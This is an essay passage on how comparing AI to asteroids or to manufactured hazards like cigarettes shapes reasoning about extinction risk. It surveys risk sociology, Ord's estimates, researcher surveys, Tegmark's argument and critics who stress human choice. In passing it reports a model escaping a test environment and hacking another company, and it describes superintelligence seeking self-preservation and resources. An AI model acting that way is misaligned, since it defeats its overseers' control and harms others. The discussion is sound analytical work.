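# Threats that arrive and threats we build: how the choice of comparison shapes reasoning about AI risk

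## What separates a threat that arrives from a threat we build

Many researchers think that sufficiently advanced AI could cause a global disaster, possibly including human extinction. Nobody has lived through such a disaster, so people who want to explain the danger, or play it down, usually turn to something more familiar. Some compare AI to an asteroid heading for Earth or a natural pandemic. Others compare it to harmful products that companies kept selling, such as cigarettes or leaded petrol. These two kinds of comparison can lead to quite different conclusions about what to expect and what to do.

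The asteroid that struck what is now the town of Chicxulub in Mexico about 66 million years ago is an example of a threat that arrives. It was probably about 10 kilometres across, and *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk* (Acemoglu, 2021) describes how it killed all life within 1,000 kilometres. The dinosaurs died out, along with about three quarters of the other species on Earth. Cigarettes are an example of a threat we build. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) compared the two hazards by average deaths per year. They assumed that an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe happens about once every 500,000 years and would kill 1.5 billion people, an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Tobacco was then killing about 3 million people a year.

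That comparison is only about the number of deaths. The differences that matter for AI are in who gains from the hazard, who is to blame for it, whether anyone can stop it, and what people would see first.

Nobody gains from an asteroid strike, but a cigarette earns money for the grower, the manufacturer, the shop and the tax authority, and the smoker enjoys it. The two threats also differ in who can be blamed. Nobody made the asteroid, so the most we could do is blame a government that declined to look for it. Cigarettes have makers and sellers, and for a long time they had respectable supporters. The British sociologist Giddens (1999) recalls in *Risk and Responsibility* that doctors encouraged smoking as a way to relax until about thirty years before he wrote.

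Stopping an asteroid is an engineering problem. Nobody needs to be persuaded, but we may lack the means. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, note that none of the deflection methods so far devised would work on an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction. Stopping cigarettes requires no new technology, since the factories could close. The obstacle is that some people want to smoke and others earn their living from cigarettes.

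Astronomers can get warning of an asteroid impact by spotting the asteroid with a telescope and calculating its orbit. Sagan and Ostro expected many decades of notice for most asteroids, but only a few months for comets from far beyond Neptune. The first sign of harm from cigarettes was illness in people who had already smoked for years, and researchers needed statistics to connect the illness to smoking.

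### The main terms

A *threat that arrives* (an exogenous hazard) is a danger whose source does not depend on what people choose to make or do, such as an asteroid on a collision course. A *threat we build* (an endogenous hazard) is a danger produced by an activity that people choose and usually gain from, as with the cigarette.

A *reference class* is the group of past cases to which someone assigns a new case in order to predict how it will go. Insurers can work out a driver's chance of an accident this way because they have plenty of past data, as Giddens (2000) points out in *The Second Globalization Debate*. They could not do the same for BSE, the cattle disease that alarmed Britain in the 1990s, because nobody knew how many people would fall ill from eating infected beef, or when.

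The class we put a threat in can settle an argument before anyone has looked at the evidence. Sagan and Ostro observed that if asteroids are classed with ordinary causes of death, a critic could fairly say that money would do more good in campaigns against smoking or infant dehydration. One can reply that the end of civilization is a different kind of disaster, but then, they added, asteroids have to be weighed against others of that kind, such as new pandemics, biological weapons and unexpected feedbacks in global warming, even though the astronomy hasn't changed.

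A *distorting comparison* is one whose conclusion depends on a feature that the familiar case has and the new case lacks. Comparing AI to asteroids and concluding that nobody would be responsible for an AI disaster is distorting, because people make AI. Comparing AI to cigarettes and concluding that the harm would build up slowly, leaving time to count the victims and change the law, may also be distorting, if an advanced AI could do its damage all at once.

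*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Misaligned AI* (some writers prefer "unaligned") is AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. The most serious scenarios usually involve AI that is both superintelligent and misaligned.

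### Where the distinction comes from

Sociologists worked out most of the theory behind this distinction in the 1980s and 1990s, with nuclear power, pollution and food scares in mind.

Giddens separates external risk from manufactured risk. External risk covers events that strike individuals unexpectedly, as if from outside, but happen often enough across a population to be broadly predictable. Such events can be tabulated and therefore insured against, and Giddens argues that both private insurance and the welfare state grew up on this basis. Manufactured risk comes from human development itself, especially science and technology. It puts people in situations with very little historical precedent, so they often do not know what the risks are, let alone how likely they are. Giddens thinks that sometime in the second half of the twentieth century people began to worry less about what nature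 could do to them and more about what they had done to nature.

Giddens's categories do not exactly match the two kinds of threat defined above. He counts unemployment as an external risk, although human decisions produce it, because it hits the individual from outside and at a measurable rate. A giant asteroid also comes from outside, but is far too rare for any insurer's tables. His categories combine two properties that often, but not always, go together, namely where a hazard comes from and how well anyone can calculate it.

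The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that in what he called the risk society, modern economies produce hazards as systematically as they produce wealth. Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, describes these hazards as "a wholesale product of industrialization". People could smell the filth of a medieval city, he writes, but they typically cannot sense radiation or traces of poison in food, so at first they learn of them only through experts, who may disagree. Modern hazards, he argues, are also profitable for those who sell the remedies. They have what Beck calls a boomerang effect, because sooner or later they harm the people who produce them or profit from them. A tobacco executive could avoid the harm from smoking by not smoking, but the owner of a company that built a misaligned superintelligence could not escape the harm it caused.

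Beck sharply distinguished these hazards from older ones such as plagues and famines, which he saw as strokes of fate because they did not follow from decisions. The historian Toner disputes this in *Risk in the Roman World*. Romans accused the emperor Nero of deliberately causing the Great Fire of Rome, which suggests they did not see it as a stroke of fate, and they took many practical steps to manage the dangers around them. Toner sees the modern attitude to risk as a shift along a spectrum. This objection weakens Beck's view of ancient people as passive much more than it weakens the claim that industry has created new hazards.

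In *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, Iguchi summarizes a distinction drawn by Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist. Luhmann speaks of danger when people attribute a possible loss to something external, such as God, nature or other people, and of risk when they attribute it to a decision. The same possible loss can therefore be a risk to those who make the decision and a danger to those who have no say in it. Iguchi applies this to the dispute over the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which followed an earthquake and a tsunami. People who attribute the meltdown to the tsunami are describing a danger, while those who attribute it to the decision to run reactors on that coast are describing a risk that someone took.

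Luhmann's point explains much about the comparisons people choose for AI. In his terms, a company that trains a powerful system takes a risk, while a farmer on another continent whom nobody consulted faces a danger. To the farmer, that danger may look much like an asteroid. The asteroid comparison can therefore describe most people's position accurately while misdescribing where the hazard comes from. The terms "arrives" and "build" refer to a threat's source, so AI counts as a threat we build even for people who had no part in building it.

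### Ord's estimates and the record of survival

The best-known attempt to quantify the two kinds of threat is *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The book is about existential catastrophe, which *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* defines as any event that would destroy humanity's potential. Extinction is the clearest case, and a permanent collapse of civilization is another. McAleese, Acemoglu, and Wiblin and colleagues report the following estimates from Ord for the next hundred years.

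| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural sources together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics (which Ord does not count as natural) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All sources, natural and human-made | 1 in 6 |

On these figures, AI alone is a thousand times as dangerous as all natural hazards combined. Ord warned readers not to take the numbers as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". The estimates date from 2020, before today's AI systems existed.

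The natural figure and the AI figure were reached in very different ways. Ord's argument about natural hazards covers all of them at once, including those nobody has discovered yet. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about one in 500 million. Since humanity did survive them, the true risk is almost certainly much lower than 1% per century.

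Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this into a formal bound. They assumed a constant annual extinction rate μ, so that the probability of surviving at least *t* years is e^(−μt), and asked which values of μ would make 200,000 years of survival too improbable to believe. The probability of surviving that long is one in a million at an annual rate of one in 14,000, and one in ten at a rate of one in 87,000. They concluded that the true rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the one-in-ten standard gives a rate below one in 870,000 per year, or roughly one in 8,700 per century, which is close to Ord's figure. The one-in-a-million standard, applied to *Homo sapiens* alone, excludes only rates above about one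 in 140 per century, so how reassuring the record is depends on the standard of proof and which ancestors are counted.

One objection is that only survivors can examine their record, so every species that does so will find that it has survived, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that the length of the record is still evidence about the hazards. If natural hazards typically wiped out a species like ours within 1,000 years, the few species that lived long enough to study their past would mostly have learned to do so very quickly and would see a short history, whereas ours is long. In their simplest model, correcting for this bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The argument fails if intelligent observers need a fixed period to develop, say 195,000 years with no chance of arriving sooner, because then every observer sees a long record whatever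 the hazards. They consider that implausible, since biological and cultural change nearly always involves some luck. They also checked their result against the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other human species, and found it consistent.

None of this carries over to new technologies. People have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and the same calculation at the one-in-ten standard excludes only annual extinction rates above roughly one in 35, which offers no reassurance. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so there is no record from which to exclude any rate.

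Waiting may not supply the missing evidence either. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, and step risks, which are concentrated in a single transition. Asteroids pose a state risk, and every quiet century is some evidence that the risk is low. Possessing nuclear weapons is also a state risk, although people built them. Creating the first superintelligence would be a step risk, and the years before it provide little evidence of how it would go.

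Ord's figure for AI is therefore a judgement. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he gives about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, about a 20% chance that humanity fails to come through the transition in charge of its future, which multiply to 10%. Someone who puts the second number at 2% gets 1%, and the fossil record can't show which estimate is right. Ord says the missing record does not show that human-made risks are high. It means only that we lack the reassurance we have for natural hazards, and that any case for high or low risk has to rest on other grounds.

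### Where the line blurs

Pandemics are the hardest case to classify. A virus can pass from an animal to a person without anyone deciding anything, but people farm the animals, and their aircraft carry the infection around the world. Ord leaves pandemics out of his natural category because modern life may have raised the risk, so humanity's long record of survival no longer puts a safe limit on it. Viruses can also escape from laboratories, as SARS did from a Beijing institute in 2004. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock leaked from a British research site through a badly maintained pipe, and it leaked again two weeks after the repairs. Whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory is still disputed. The distinction is still of some use here, since Ord rates engineered pandemics about 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. Natural selection favours germs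 that spread, and a germ that kills all its hosts stops spreading, but someone designing a weapon may want to kill every host.

An earthquake has a natural trigger, but much of the damage depends on where people put a city, how strong they make its buildings and whether they enforce the building code. A tremor that cracks plaster in one town can bury thousands in another. The historian Lübken, in *On the Role of Natural Hazards and Catastrophes*, traces how people stopped regarding such disasters as acts of God and came to see them as partly a side effect of modernization, as industry, cities and growing populations changed the pattern of damage. Even the weather may no longer be a purely external threat. Giddens suggested that some of the "natural" disasters that nearly ruined the Lloyd's insurance market in London were possibly not natural at all, because a changing climate had influenced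 them.

The same holds for rocks from space. In 1908 one burst over Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. If the same rock had come fifty years later, when two nuclear powers were watching for an attack, it might have set off a nuclear war, according to the London Review of Books' *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*.

Sagan and Ostro found that any technology that can push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth can also push a harmless one onto it. Sagan called this the "asteroid deflection dilemma", as Skeptic magazine recounts. Causing a collision is harder than preventing one, but not by orders of magnitude. In 1994, astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids around a kilometre across, and only about one a century would pass close enough for anyone to redirect it into the Earth. One candidate, 1991 OA, would come within reach in 2070, and nuclear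 explosions totalling about 60 megatons would be enough to redirect it. But roughly 2,000 such asteroids probably existed, and once a survey had catalogued nearly all of them, an attacker might need to wait only a few years for a suitable one.

Sagan and Ostro therefore favoured the survey and opposed building the means of deflection in advance. They put the chance of a civilization-threatening impact in the next century at one in a few thousand, and a survey would probably give decades of notice, so little would be lost by waiting until someone found an asteroid on course to hit Earth. The plan was weaker against comets, which would give only a few months' notice, too little time to build anything. They accepted that gap because they thought a defence against comets was beyond the world's means and would create worse dangers.

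Founders Pledge takes the opposite view in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. The disagreement is hard to resolve because only natural impacts have a record. Astronomers can estimate their rate from craters on the Earth and the Moon. Sagan and Ostro could say only that the chance of a government or a fanatic aiming an asteroid at the Earth was unknown and probably much higher than the chance of a natural impact.

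## The case for treating AI as a danger coming toward us

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in TIME in April 2023, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark compares AI to a large asteroid heading for Earth. He asks readers to suppose that half of astronomers give the asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Most people would expect governments to start working to deflect it. Tegmark then cites a survey in which, he writes, half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In his view, the main responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation".

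The argument keeps the probability and the outcome the same and changes only the cause, so anyone who would act on the asteroid but not on AI has to explain why the cause matters. The argument still holds if 10% is a hundred times too high. The chance would then be one in 1,000, and Sagan and Ostro thought a chance of one in a few thousand per century was reason enough to search the sky for asteroids. But a telescope survey is cheap and slowing down AI would be expensive, so the comparison is better at showing that the danger deserves a response than at showing how large the response should be.

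### The excuses

Most of the essay is a list of thirteen excuses for doing nothing, nearly all worded as if people were talking about an asteroid. Nine of them deny the danger, play it down or welcome it.

"There is no asteroid" stands for the view that intelligence is something mysterious that only brains have, so nobody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. Tegmark calls this view carbon chauvinism. He thinks intelligence is information processing, and that it doesn't matter whether carbon or silicon atoms do the processing.

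People who say "It won't hit us for a long time" accept that AGI is possible but expect it to take decades. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark replies that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, had recently cut his estimate from 20 to 50 years to 20 or less. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date by which other researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence also moved closer, from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one.

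A third excuse is that talk of extinction from AI distracts from more pressing problems, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and lost jobs. Tegmark wants more attention for those too. But he compares the objection to refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because it would distract from climate change, and adds that if humanity dies out, the other problems stop mattering. That reply will persuade only people who already think extinction from AI is fairly likely, and many who raise the objection don't.

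"The asteroid will stop before hitting us" and "The asteroid will almost stop" both express the hope that AI will level off around human ability. Tegmark answers with an old argument from the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still. Human engineers take years to double a technology's power, but machines working without them might take weeks or hours, and Tegmark thinks only the laws of physics would set a limit. He had often heard the objection that large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, are unlikely to improve themselves rapidly. He replies that Good's argument allows the design to change, and that much better designs must exist because Einstein's brain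 outdid GPT-4 at physics after learning from far less data, on 12 watts of power.

Three years later, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw a real risk that AI would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

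People who argue that "we'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" often assume that an AI would have to be evil or conscious to do serious harm. Tegmark's counterexample is the West African black rhino. People drove it to extinction without hating it, because they were cleverer and had other plans for its habitat and horns. A superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, and humanity might die out as a side effect it could not foresee.

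To those who say "We've already taken all necessary precautions", he lists four things that cautious people would once have told developers never to do with a powerful AI: teach it to code, connect it to the internet, let outside programmers build on it, or start an arms race. By 2023 the industry had done all four. People could make the same excuse about an asteroid, but his answer is about how companies behaved.

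People who make the remaining two excuses in this group welcome the disaster. Some think humanity deserves to be hit, and Tegmark replies that their low opinion of humanity does not entitle them to doom everyone else. Others see superintelligence as the natural next stage of cosmic life. Tegmark objects that the range of possible minds is vast, so one that people stumbled into creating would probably lack anything like human consciousness or compassion, and would seem to us more like "an unstoppable plague" than a descendant.

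### What the comparison does well

An asteroid can be dangerous without being malicious. Much of the scepticism about dangerous AI concerns whether a machine could have goals of its own, and comparing AI to an asteroid lets a reader set that question aside and ask how much damage is possible. Tegmark asks whether someone fleeing an AI-powered heat-seeking missile would be comforted to hear that AI can't be conscious. The comparison also lets a reader set aside the motives of the people who build AI. Tegmark believes that the leaders of the AGI companies have the best intentions, but this does not reduce the danger he describes.

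Comparing AI to an asteroid also makes it easier for people to work together. People can plan a response to an asteroid without first settling whose fault it is, because nobody launched it. Rivals also have a reason to share what they know, since the asteroid threatens everyone. A company director can agree that an asteroid is dangerous without admitting fault.

Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines* recounts that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has warned about superintelligence for years. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell uses aliens in place of an asteroid. He imagines that a superior alien civilization emails the United Nations to say it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply. Russell argues that a real message like this would cause uproar,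 whereas the prospect of superhuman AI within a similar period had caused rather little.

Unlike an asteroid, which follows its orbit whatever people do, aliens much cleverer than us could anticipate our defences and get round them, as a superintelligence could. We also would not know what they wanted. But aliens would arrive with their aims already formed, whereas developers have some influence over what an AI will aim at. Tegmark describes a research community that is trying to align superintelligence before it exists.

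Pandemics are a familiar threat. A virus has no malice, and it crosses borders and copies itself, as software can. Most governments already accept that preparing for pandemics is part of their job, so comparing AI to a pandemic suggests that someone should prepare for AI too.

### The one-sentence statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, as well as the heads of three companies racing to build the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the environmentalist Bill McKibben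 and several scientists at Chinese institutions also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

The organizers kept the sentence short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it. In the preamble, the organizers explained that experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also wanted experts who took these risks seriously to know how many others did. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a simpler reason in an email quoted in Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, writing that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

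The wording puts AI beside one hazard that mostly arrives and another that governments built, without specifying which one AI resembles more or equating the size of the risks. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, describing the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

The sentence treats AI as a danger that everybody faces. It mentions no company and asks nothing in particular of anyone, which probably helps to explain how Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could all sign it. It also omits that companies choose to build AI, as critics including Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan soon pointed out. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* three years later were much more specific. They explained why the people creating the danger find it hard to stop, describing each company and country as "under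 intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed both statements.

### What researchers estimate

Tegmark's 10% comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted 4,271 researchers, and 738 (about 17%) replied. Only 149 answered the most direct question about extinction with a figure. "Half of AI researchers" therefore means half of a minority who chose to reply and who may not think like the rest. Worried researchers may have been more willing to reply, but a low response rate alone does not show which way the results are skewed.

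Another question asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) reports that the median respondent put 5% on the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". With a median of 5%, at most half of the respondents can have answered 10% or higher.

AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the result for a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was again 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. This pattern is strange if we take the comparison with astronomers seriously, because people would suspect a problem with the measurements if astronomers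 disagreed this much about one asteroid.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the same question before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. They think this was partly because people who attend such events are already worried, though they had also changed the wording slightly and more than two years had passed.

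The wording of questions also affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that researchers' median forecasts in the 2023 survey differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about machines able to do people's work or about the full automation of labour. Some questions also told respondents to assume that someone would eventually build machines able to outperform people at every task. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that not every researcher accepts this assumption. He would have preferred a careful analysis of the risks to a survey focused on how much to worry.

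Newer surveys give mixed results. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, remaining a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if it progressed rapidly, matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Extinction should be less likely than this, since it would require a far higher death toll. The experts' estimates also depend heavily on how fast AI develops, which is partly up to its developers, whereas the chance of a natural asteroid strike does not depend on any comparable choice.

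A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers were very different from the popular image of a profession fixated on extinction. The two kinds of result are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. Someone who gives a low estimate may also be unhappy with the pace of development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

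Researchers still use the 10% figure. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote on X that his personal view put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number sounds scientific and suggests the expert knows something other people don't, but no data support it.

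Shendruk has identified a real weakness in the comparison. Astronomers use an asteroid's observed orbit to calculate the chance of an impact, and they revise that figure as more observations come in, as they did in 2025 with the asteroid 2024 YR4. A researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction has no such observations and, like Ord, is making a judgement. That is as much a reason to distrust an estimate of 0.1% as one of 10%. A more modest version of Tegmark's argument still holds. Many well-informed people think the chance is at least a few per cent, and nobody would ignore an asteroid if astronomers said the same about it.

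### Where the asteroid stops fitting

The remaining four excuses on Tegmark's list make little sense when applied to a real asteroid, because they are about something that people want.

The clearest example is "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable". Tegmark accepts that an aligned superintelligence might end disease and poverty, and that even AGI could bring enormous wealth and power to particular people, companies and governments. He answers that the benefits depend on surviving. But the asteroid comparison assumes that AI's arrival would be a collision, which is where he and his opponents really disagree. Someone who expects developers to keep AI under control sees a valuable machine with some risk attached, and will not accept the comparison.

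"Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" is a joke about national rivalry. A month earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the loudest objection Tegmark heard was "But China!" He replies that losing control to "alien digital minds" would be worse than losing it to Chinese minds, and that the race is probably a suicide race that only the AI can win. The joke works because no country would compete to be hit by an asteroid, whereas countries compete over AI because their leaders expect to own it.

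Under "Don't talk about the asteroid", Tegmark suggests that technology companies keep quiet about superintelligence because they fear regulation, and researchers because they fear losing funding. An astronomer who discovered a dangerous asteroid would have little reason to hide it.

The last excuse is that superintelligence is inevitable. An asteroid strike would be inevitable if no rocket could reach the asteroid in time, but people who call superintelligence inevitable usually mean that nobody will agree to stop building it, which is a prediction about human behaviour. Here Tegmark abandons the asteroid comparison and writes that humanity is "racing toward a cliff", with time left to slow down or change course. A cliff does not move, so the danger in this picture comes entirely from people running toward it. An interviewee in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial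 superintelligence* (2025) rejected inevitability on historical grounds, calling it "obviously not true" that people always build whatever promises profit and power.

Adam McKay's 2021 comedy *Don't Look Up*, which gave Tegmark his title, has the same difficulty and handles it cleverly. Two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy life on Earth, but the president, worried about the midterm elections, decides to "sit tight and assess". NASA eventually gets a mission to deflect the comet with nuclear weapons. Then a technology billionaire named Peter Isherwell finds that the comet contains $32 trillion worth of materials for making phones and computers, as Mother Jones' *If You Think “Don’t Look Up” Is Just an Allegory* recounts. Isherwell persuades the president to abandon the mission and let his company break up the comet and mine the pieces. Supporters praise the jobs this will bring,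 but the plan fails and the comet hits Earth.

Making the comet valuable gives some people a reason to oppose deflecting it. A satire about climate change needs such people because fossil fuels have owners, workers and customers. Isherwell is a complicated villain. He believes the comet will end poverty, takes offence when someone calls him a businessman, and insists that the evolution of the human species is at stake. His arguments resemble several of the excuses on Tegmark's list.

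Most critics took the comet in *Don't Look Up* as a symbol of climate change. Dupré, in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, calls the film "one big metaphor" for climate change but notes that Tegmark thinks the story can also apply to AGI. Mother Jones accepts the climate reading but finds it too narrow, and warns that allegories can "function like blinders". It reads the film as being about any threat to human survival, including malevolent AI, in which the interests of business and humanity diverge. That broader reading supports Tegmark's use of the story.

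Even a valuable comet is an awkward comparison for a problem that people made. Isherwell ruins the attempt to deflect the comet, but he did not create it, whereas an AI company that lost control of its system would have built the system that did the damage. Nobody has yet profited from the comet either, so deflecting it would take away only the hope of profit. By contrast, fossil fuels already heat people's homes, and AI companies already have customers and staff who depend on them.

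## The case for treating AI as something companies choose to build

Some critics think it is harmful to compare AI to an asteroid, because nobody makes an asteroid. They argue that talking about AI as an approaching danger hides the people who are producing it. These critics disagree about how large the danger is. Some doubt that AI will cause human extinction, or think the possibility is too speculative to plan around. Others expect extinction if companies keep building more powerful systems. The two camps often attack each other in public, but both insist that people are choosing to build AI.

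### Coxon's resignation

This argument reached a very large audience after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

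Coxon described AI as something people do. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he wrote, in a post that Ball quotes in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. He added that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and complained that people who believe this go on building it. An astronomer who believed the same about an asteroid would not be responsible for the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders made the same complaint as Coxon the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

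### Critics who doubt or play down extinction

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made an early version of the argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, written in May 2023 in reply to the one-sentence statement on extinction. They objected that a focus on risk "from AI" suggests a machine acting alone and leaves out people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and to do it much sooner.

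In 2023 Lazar and colleagues also put a dilemma to the company leaders who had signed. They argued that leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, while those who thought the danger was further off should prioritise more urgent harms. They assumed that most signatories thought it was further off. That is harder to assume now that people at the leading companies say they may be close to automating AI research, so the demand to shut down is now the more awkward of the two for company leaders.

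Their central claim is that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. So before anyone discusses rules for a godlike AI, they would ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating one. The contrast with pandemics is fair, since a virus can mutate and spread without anyone deciding it should. The contrast with nuclear war is weaker, because people made every nuclear weapon and after eighty years have still not managed to get rid of them. People at least have an advantage with superintelligence, since nobody has built it yet.

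Narayanan later developed these ideas with Sayash Kapoor, another Princeton computer scientist. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". They see AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They did not mean "normal" to trivialize AI. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they later explained that in an ideal world the title would have been simply "AI as Technology".

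Much of the case rests on the many human decisions between an invention and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Electric dynamos were in use for nearly forty years before they measurably raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Adoption tends to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

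Narayanan and Kapoor use this point against a famous thought experiment, in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They think no organization would give such a system that much power, because anything that took its instructions so literally would already have failed in a less important job. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

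Events in July 2026 weaken that answer. IT Brief's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026) recounts OpenAI's statement that one of its experimental models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic announced something similar, and the two announcements came about a week apart. Nobody had decided to trust these models with the access they obtained. Still, both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added safeguards, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to respond when a system misbehaves.

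Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, a term they explain with the example of an asteroid. In early 2025, astronomers gave 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and the estimate reflected imperfect measurements, so further observations could settle the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it depends on events that have not happened yet, and better measurements cannot remove that uncertainty. They group misalignment with the asteroid because the true risk might be zero and research might show that it is.

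It is strange to class misalignment as a speculative risk if human choices decide how AI turns out. The risk would then depend partly on how carefully companies train their systems and how much they hurry. That makes it more like the risk of war than like an asteroid's orbit, which is fixed before anyone measures it. Even a speculative risk may deserve attention, as the asteroid 2024 YR4 did.

### The objections of autumn 2026

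Coxon's resignation brought a wave of criticism, in which several separate objections tended to run together.

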